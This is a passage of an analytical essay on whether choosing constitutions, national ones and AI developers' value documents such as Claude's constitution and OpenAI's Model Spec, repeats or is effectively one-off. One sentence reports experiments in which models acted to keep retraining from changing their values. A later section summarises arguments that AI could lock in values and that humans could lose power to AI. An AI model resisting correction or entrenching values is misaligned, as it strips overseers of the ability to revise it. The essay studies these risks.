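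The harder a constitution is to amend, the less choosing it resembles a repeated decision. In the United States, three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, so a proposal can fail even when most people support it. Such a requirement would be more troubling if the constitution were chosen by lottery. If a quarter of the voters won the draw, they could require four fifths of the votes for any amendment. They could then block every change for as long as they kept their support, even though three quarters of the voters had never wanted their constitution.

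New constitutions also usually keep much of what was in the old ones. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match. After a year of amendments, the correlation with the earlier version was 0.98, so replacement clearly changes a constitution more than amendment does.

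The figure of 0.53 measures similarity of content, not copied wording, and it can't show how much of that similarity comes from the earlier result. Constitutions in unrelated countries also resemble each other, since most set up courts and legislatures. Drafters may also keep a provision because people still want it, which is compatible with the third test.

Keeping provisions merely because they are already there can greatly disadvantage a losing faction. Suppose a country adopts four constitutions in turn. On some question, such as the powers of the president, each constitution after the first has an even chance of copying the previous answer, and otherwise the country draws a fresh ballot. The four rounds then count as about 1.9 independent ones, and a quarter-sized faction's chance of never getting its way on that question rises from 32 to 50 percent.

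The first constitution may also matter more than its successors. For example, it may settle who owns the land, and later drafters may be unable to undo this without taking property from people who have come to depend on it. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to fear decisions about property rights enough to demand near-unanimity for them. If an early round settles such questions permanently, later rounds can't spread out the stakes.

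### Jefferson's nineteen years

Countries could choose their constitutions on fixed dates instead of waiting for a crisis or an ambitious president. In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He thought the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no rights over it after death, and so can't bind the next with its laws or debts.

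Jefferson took the figure of 19 years from a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. The table implied that half of the people aged 21 or over at any given moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, or about 19 years. Jefferson concluded that enforcing a law any longer would be "an act of force, and not of right", because most of the adults alive when it was made would be dead.

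He foresaw the reply that each generation is already free because it can repeal whatever it dislikes. He answered that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way, but representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. This is a strong argument for the first test, since a right to reopen a decision does little for people who can't use it. Expiry shifts the burden to those who want to keep the old constitution.

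Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He admired the idea but doubted it would work. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and regular revisions might create factions that would not otherwise exist. If people failed to agree on a replacement in time, the country could be left without a government. If ordinary laws expired too, property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because nobody could be sure of keeping it.

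Madison also argued that the living benefit from improvements the dead made, and that a debt taken on to repel an invasion may protect people who aren't yet born. He thought obligations could pass from one generation to the next as long as the debts did not exceed the benefits.

Madison's deepest objection concerned consent. He believed that majorities could bind minorities only because everyone had first agreed to majority rule. People born later never took part in that agreement, so unless their silence counted as assent, each of them would have to accept the rule expressly on reaching adulthood. Madison therefore treated silence as assent. That inference is least convincing for a persistent minority, whose members may stay silent because they know that objecting won't change anything.

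A lottery would make Madison's worry about factions more serious. Under majority rule, a group with a quarter of the votes has little to gain from organizing around the constitution's expiry date if a secure majority opposes the group. Under a lottery, that group would have a 25 percent chance of writing the whole constitution.

### A generation that lives through one round

Scheduled expiry would help with the first test and give each constitution the same length of time. It would not by itself protect past losers, because a ruler like Vargas could declare the expiry clause void, like any other. It also would not stop drafters from copying the old text.

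Even if everything went as planned, few people would see many rounds. Jefferson estimated that a person of 21 could expect to live another 34 years, and so see one or two expiry dates. An adult life of 60 years would usually include three, but a faction with a quarter of the population would still have a 42 percent chance of never winning. Ten rounds would reduce that chance to about 6 percent but take 190 years.

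The faction might last that long if it were a religious or linguistic community, and its members might care how their descendants fare. But if claims to fairness belong to individuals, as they do on Broome's account, a win in the tenth round can't satisfy the claims of those who died after losing the first. For a generation that sees only one round, the lottery is a one-off decision, so expiry can't give that generation a proportional share.

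Expiry does make the lottery fairer to later generations. If a country draws one ballot for a permanent constitution, the box contains only the ballots of people alive at the founding, and people born later have no chance of having theirs drawn. With a draw every 19 years, each generation puts its own ballots in the box. Expiry also limits how long the losers must live under a constitution they opposed, provided the winners do nothing irreversible in the meantime.

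Shorter terms would give each person more rounds. With a draw every five years, a 60-year adult life would include twelve, and a faction with a quarter of the votes would see its chance of never winning fall to 3 percent. But Madison's objections would be much stronger, and a faction that meant to abolish the draws would have more opportunities. With 1 percent of the votes, it would have about a 10 percent chance of taking over within 190 years if each constitution lasted 19 years, and about 32 percent if each lasted five.

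## Whether choices about AI values and a shared AI constitution repeat

An AI constitution is a document stating the values and priorities that a developer trains an AI system to follow. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. National constitutions last 17 years on average, whereas OpenAI has published at least seven versions of the Model Spec in two and a half years. If people chose such documents by lottery, a faction that lost one draw might seem to have many more chances to win.

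How many chances a group would have to win depends on whether the lottery decides one developer's current document, the values that successive models inherit, or a single constitution shared by all developers. In each case, it matters whether people reopen the choice in practice, whether past losers can still win, whether a new decision reflects current opinion rather than the last result, and whether one round carries most of the stakes.

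### One draw applied to a billion conversations

Suppose a developer chooses its constitution by drawing one of 100 ballots and then trains a model on it. If the model has a billion conversations, a faction with 25 ballots has a 25 percent chance that its values apply in all of them and a 75 percent chance that they apply in none. The same draw decides every conversation, so they count as one decision.

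The developer could instead train a separate model on each faction's document and pick one at random for every conversation. The faction's share of the conversations would almost certainly be within a hundredth of a percentage point of 25 percent. So many draws would in effect divide the conversations between the factions, with hardly any luck involved. But this would give ten million conversations to a faction with 1 percent of the ballots, however dangerous its values, and users might get conflicting advice on the same question from one day to the next.

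### Lotteries in proposals for AI values

Anthropic and OpenAI don't use lotteries to write their documents, but lotteries come up in research on how to combine conflicting values. Ecoffet and Lehman explain their appeal through a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that a voting rule that doesn't use chance must have at least one of three faults: it makes one moral theory a permanent dictator, it can choose an action when every theory ranks another above it, or adding a losing action can change which of the others wins. Random dictatorship, which picks a theory by lot and follows its choice, avoids the first fault because nobody fixes in advance which theory will decide.

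Random dictatorship also gives the same result however finely the designers divide up the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a rule that doesn't use chance, in which a theory's voting strength is the square root of its credence. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, might have a credence of 40 percent and so a strength of 0.63. It would lose to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the well-being they produce, with a credence of 60 percent and a strength of 0.77. If the designers then split deontology into two versions with a credence of 20 percent each, the two have a combined strength of 0.89 and deontology wins. Under random dictatorship, deontology's total chance of being chosen would stay at 40 percent.

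Ecoffet and Lehman still reject the lottery because of the missed compromises and the doomsday button. They point out that each update of the credences risks another draw, and the same is true of each revision of a document. If OpenAI had drawn a ballot for each of seven versions of the Model Spec, a faction with 1 percent of the ballots would have had a 7 percent chance of writing at least one. But a bad version does less harm if the developer can soon replace it.

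Their experiments with Nash voting, which uses no lottery, show a different benefit of repetition. A separate program votes on behalf of each theory from a limited budget of votes, and the machine takes the action with the most votes after weighting them by credence. In the test, a runaway trolley will hit a number of people unless the machine diverts it towards one bystander. With a single trolley, each program used all its votes, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. With two trolleys in a row, and no information about how many people the second would endanger, the programs saved some votes if the first endangered few, so the number of people had some effect on the decision.

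A series of decisions lets each side give way when little is at stake and insist when the stakes are high. Factions that choose a constitution only once have no later decision to save their influence for. The evidence is slight, since Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, in simple grid worlds, and the training was sometimes unstable.

Preference training, in which developers adjust a model according to which of two answers people prefer, can also be read as a lottery. Suppose a developer trains a model until no rival could give answers that a randomly chosen person would prefer more than half the time. The model's answer probabilities then form a maximal lottery, because no other lottery is more popular. In the earlier example of 100 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle, the model would give answer *a* 30 percent of the time, *b* 50 percent and *c* 20 percent.

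The model draws afresh for each answer, so in this case each possible answer gets a steady share over many conversations. But the model draws only where majorities conflict. If 75 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, it always gives A, and B's supporters lose in every conversation. Someone must also decide whose preferences count in training, and that choice affects all the answers at once.

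### How often developers revise their documents

Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the new text relies less on rigid rules and more on principles. It still keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make bioweapons. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude.

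Anthropic was training models on a version of this text before the public knew about it, so people who would have disliked that version could hardly ask the company to change it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values just after the model's release in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

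OpenAI has revised its Model Spec more often. It released a first draft with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) and then announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, where it promised to keep working on the principles, invite comments and publish new versions. The next four revisions appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the October 2026 announcement.

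| Date | Main changes to the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft |
| 12 February 2025 | Major revision, which OpenAI placed in the public domain |
| 12 September 2025 | New order of authority among instructions; principles for models that act in the world |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on mental health and on emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
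| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganization around five values; guidance on context and human oversight; removal of most style guidance |

These dates average out to a new version about every five months. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "living document", and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that it changes as the company collects feedback and finds new cases to cover. With the October 2026 version, OpenAI again invited the public to comment on its values and the compromises between them, as Infobae reported in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

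### What the revisions leave alone

Most of these revisions add cases or adjust defaults. The October 2026 version kept the red lines, which the model must never cross, and essentially kept the order in which it must obey instructions. It looks like a new start because OpenAI reorganized the whole text around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. But OpenAI said publicly that these principles were already in the document, as Infobae notes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

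OpenAI did change other parts. In September 2025 it added a principle that the model should control and disclose the side effects of its actions. Thirteen months later it lowered the principle to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI played down two sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI had treated as matters of style.

A developer can therefore revise a document often without reopening every question in it. Suppose each new version has a 90 percent chance of copying the previous answer to a question, and otherwise the developer draws a new ballot. Seven versions then count as about 1.3 independent decisions. A faction with a quarter of the ballots has a 64 percent chance of never getting its preferred answer, compared with 13 percent if all seven draws were independent. For the red lines, OpenAI's record suggests a copying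 rate of at least 90 percent.

Past losers also have no right to another hearing, because the company decides what to change. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 people's views on how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. Such surveys bring current opinion into the document, but a persistent minority could disagree with every version and never see a change. The company also has its own interests, and the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's goals.

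Later versions may also matter more, since newer models can do more. If each version mattered twice as much as the one before, even independent draws would never count as more than three equally important decisions, because the latest version would always account for more than half of the stakes.

A faction that won a draw might still not get the behaviour it wanted. *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, from CNA, reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its current models don't fully reflect the latest text. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Winning a draw over which document to use matters less if models learn the document imperfectly, and the errors won't necessarily favour the side that lost.

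In one developer's document, the defaults, such as how a model talks to teenagers, are decided repeatedly, while the red lines are close to a one-off decision. If the developer held a real lottery over the defaults at each revision, factions could get roughly proportional shares over a decade. A lottery over the red lines would give them little more than one chance. This conclusion would change if OpenAI or Anthropic reversed a fundamental value in response to people who had opposed it, or gave outsiders the power to have the red lines reconsidered.

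### Several developers at once

Several developers choosing separately resemble Amar's electoral districts. The draws could take place at the same time, so no winner could cancel the other draws. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of all use, and each draws its own constitution. Weighted by use, the four draws are equivalent to about 3.3 equal decisions. A faction with a quarter of the ballots would have a 32 percent chance of winning none of the four draws, compared with a 75 percent chance of losing a single draw.

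Those figures assume that the documents don't influence each other. Both companies have put their documents in the public domain, so a smaller developer can copy either without permission. CNA also says OpenAI's new list of values echoes Anthropic's approach. If the correlation between any two developers' results were 0.5, the four draws would count as only about 1.5 independent draws. But similar methods can produce different values. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' approaches have grown more different, since OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.

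If developers' constitutions stay different, users may not need a lottery. Someone who dislikes Claude's values can use ChatGPT, and a group that makes up a quarter of users might support its own developer. This is more like dividing a budget than repeating a lottery. Separate choices work for advice on essays or diets, where one person's choice hardly affects anyone else, but not for a system that helps to make a weapon, because people who chose a different model would still suffer.

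### What one model passes on to the next

Developers replace their models even more often than their documents. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and moved existing conversations to newer models. Releasebot records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 in October, and OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company was recommending the GPT-6.2 family by late November. Developers can train different values into each new model.

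Retirement doesn't always end an old model's influence. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, but outside developers could still use it in their own software. In August 2025 OpenAI also released two models for others to run and customize on their own machines. OpenAI can't retire those copies, although the people who run them can change the models' values without asking OpenAI.

The more serious problem for the view that these choices repeat is that present models help make their successors. Anthropic credits several Claude models among the contributors to the current constitution. Azar notes that it also uses the constitution to produce training data and rank possible answers. When an existing model does this work, the successor learns that model's interpretation of the text as well as the text itself.

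How much this matters depends on whether the influence of old models keeps growing. Suppose a faction with a quarter of the ballots cares about one question. If each new model has an even chance of inheriting the previous model's answer and otherwise gets a fresh draw, the faction has a 6 percent chance of not winning once in 20 models, compared with 0.3 percent if every draw were independent. The faction can still expect to win eventually.

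Now suppose the chance of inheriting the old answer rises from 50 percent at the first handover to 75 percent at the second and 87.5 percent at the third, so that the chance of a fresh draw halves each time. Even with infinitely many models, there would be only two fresh draws on average, including the first, and the faction would have a 58 percent chance of never winning. Developers might keep publishing new documents and releasing new models long after the answer was effectively settled.

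Researchers have also reported experiments in which models acted in ways that would keep retraining from changing their values. OpenAI's latest revision, however, adds explicit guidance that the model should support human oversight and correction. If training makes models behave this way, later choices stay easier to reopen. How long that lasts depends largely on whether each model passes this value on to the next, which it might not do.

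Ecoffet and Lehman suggest a way to keep values adjustable. They train a system in simulation under many different credences in moral theories, so that designers can later change each theory's weight without retraining the system. A developer that could do this for large models could adjust their values after training, but people who lost earlier decisions would gain from this only if they had some control over the adjustments.

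### The argument that AI could end the series

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let institutions preserve an early choice of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that such lasting institutions would be possible.

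1. An institution could preserve its values exactly. It could store AI minds that can judge new situations according to those values, use digital error correction to keep the copies accurate, and spread them over many places.
2. It could keep acting on those values. Human officials have goals of their own and eventually die, but AI systems could do all the institution's work. To prevent gradual changes in their values, the institution could restart them from an original copy, consult a fresh copy on difficult questions, or let many slightly different systems vote.
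3. It could prevent outsiders from interfering. If it had uncontested economic and military power, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a competing institution.

This would make the winner far more secure than any ruler who has rewritten a national constitution. Vargas, for example, had to rely on people who might change their minds, and some of them would outlive him.

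The second step depends on someone learning how to give AI systems the intended values, a problem that Finnveden and colleagues regard as unsolved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions about their current models support this view. But failure to solve it could also end the choice. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if developers keep building more capable systems without a solution, humans could permanently lose power to AI with values that nobody chose, which would be a loss for every faction.

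They also concede that few people may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. People who know they may be mistaken have good reason to keep their options open. But a faction that fears its rivals will lock in their values may prefer to lock in its own, just as the tolerant majority did better by entrenching itself when the minority planned to do the same. The concession is most convincing where no faction could act alone.

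Another reply is that people's values might converge if they thought for long enough, in which case it would matter little who won the first draw. Finnveden and colleagues take this seriously, but point out that an institution could protect its original values by preventing the philosophical inquiry that might change them.

In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long run. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no detailed technical report supports it. Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the missing detail, but their argument is still a chain of plausible steps about technology that doesn't exist yet.

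Doubts about whether a choice could last trillions of years have little bearing on fairness to people alive now. If an early result lasted for 60 years, most adults who lost the draw would never get another draw. For this to happen, AI systems would only need to make the choice hard to reverse for one lifetime, which requires neither perfect copies nor control of the whole world.

For now, choosing the values of a line of models is a repeated decision, but each round depends heavily on the last. It could become a one-off decision without anybody announcing it. Developers could check for this by training two successors on the same revised document, one with data from the older model and one without, and comparing how far each adopts the change. If the older model's data made little difference, and this stayed true as models did more of the work on their successors, the line would pass the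 test of reflecting current opinion. A growing difference would mean that early draws were deciding later ones. Even with a good result, the developer would still control who can put values in the draw.

### One constitution for every developer

A shared constitution would remove the protection that comes from having several developers. If the four companies above draw independently, a quarter-sized faction's share of all use has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. A single draw for all four raises it to 43 points. Users who disliked the result also could not switch to a developer with a different constitution.

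Developers might end up with a shared constitution without agreeing to one. Anyone can copy both existing documents, and a developer might find it cheaper to adopt a text that others have tested than to write its own. One document's small early lead could then turn into a monopoly, as with trams and buses.

A formal agreement would probably be harder to revise than any company's own document. OpenAI can release a new version of the Model Spec every few months because it needs nobody else's permission. If five developers all had to approve a change to a shared agreement, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, only 17 percent of proposals would pass. Governments that had signed the agreement might add vetoes too.

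The first result could also shape people's opinions before the next vote. If everyone used models trained on the same values, some people might gradually adopt those values, and the winning faction would have more ballots in the next draw, as in Pólya's urn. People would at least hear competing answers if the models differed.

On the other hand, a shared draw limits the danger from extreme factions. A faction with 1 percent of the ballots gets one chance to win instead of one per developer, though if it wins, its document governs every developer's models. Separate draws are better if developers can contain the damage from one bad document, but not if any such document could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

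A shared constitution wouldn't necessarily lock in anyone's values. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if a single AI decision-maker stands above all others and its values never change. Companies that merely agree to train on the same text could still withdraw or train on a new one. This would be much harder if governments enforced the agreement, or if models trained on the shared text did most of the enforcing.

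Stable institutions could even protect repetition. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could preserve several aims, including that people keep making decisions democratically. A shared constitution could fix a schedule of future votes and leave the values open, and AI systems could stop a winning faction from entrenching itself by cancelling later votes. People would still choose the schedule only once, so Buchanan and Tullock's advice to seek unanimous agreement would apply to it.

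Without such a schedule, choosing a constitution for all developers should count as a one-off decision. A lottery could give each faction a proportional chance, but nobody could promise the losers that later draws would make up for their loss. The choice would come closer to a repeated one if the constitution expired on fixed dates within people's lifetimes, if a minority could force a new vote, and if developers kept models trained on other values so that a different winner could take over.
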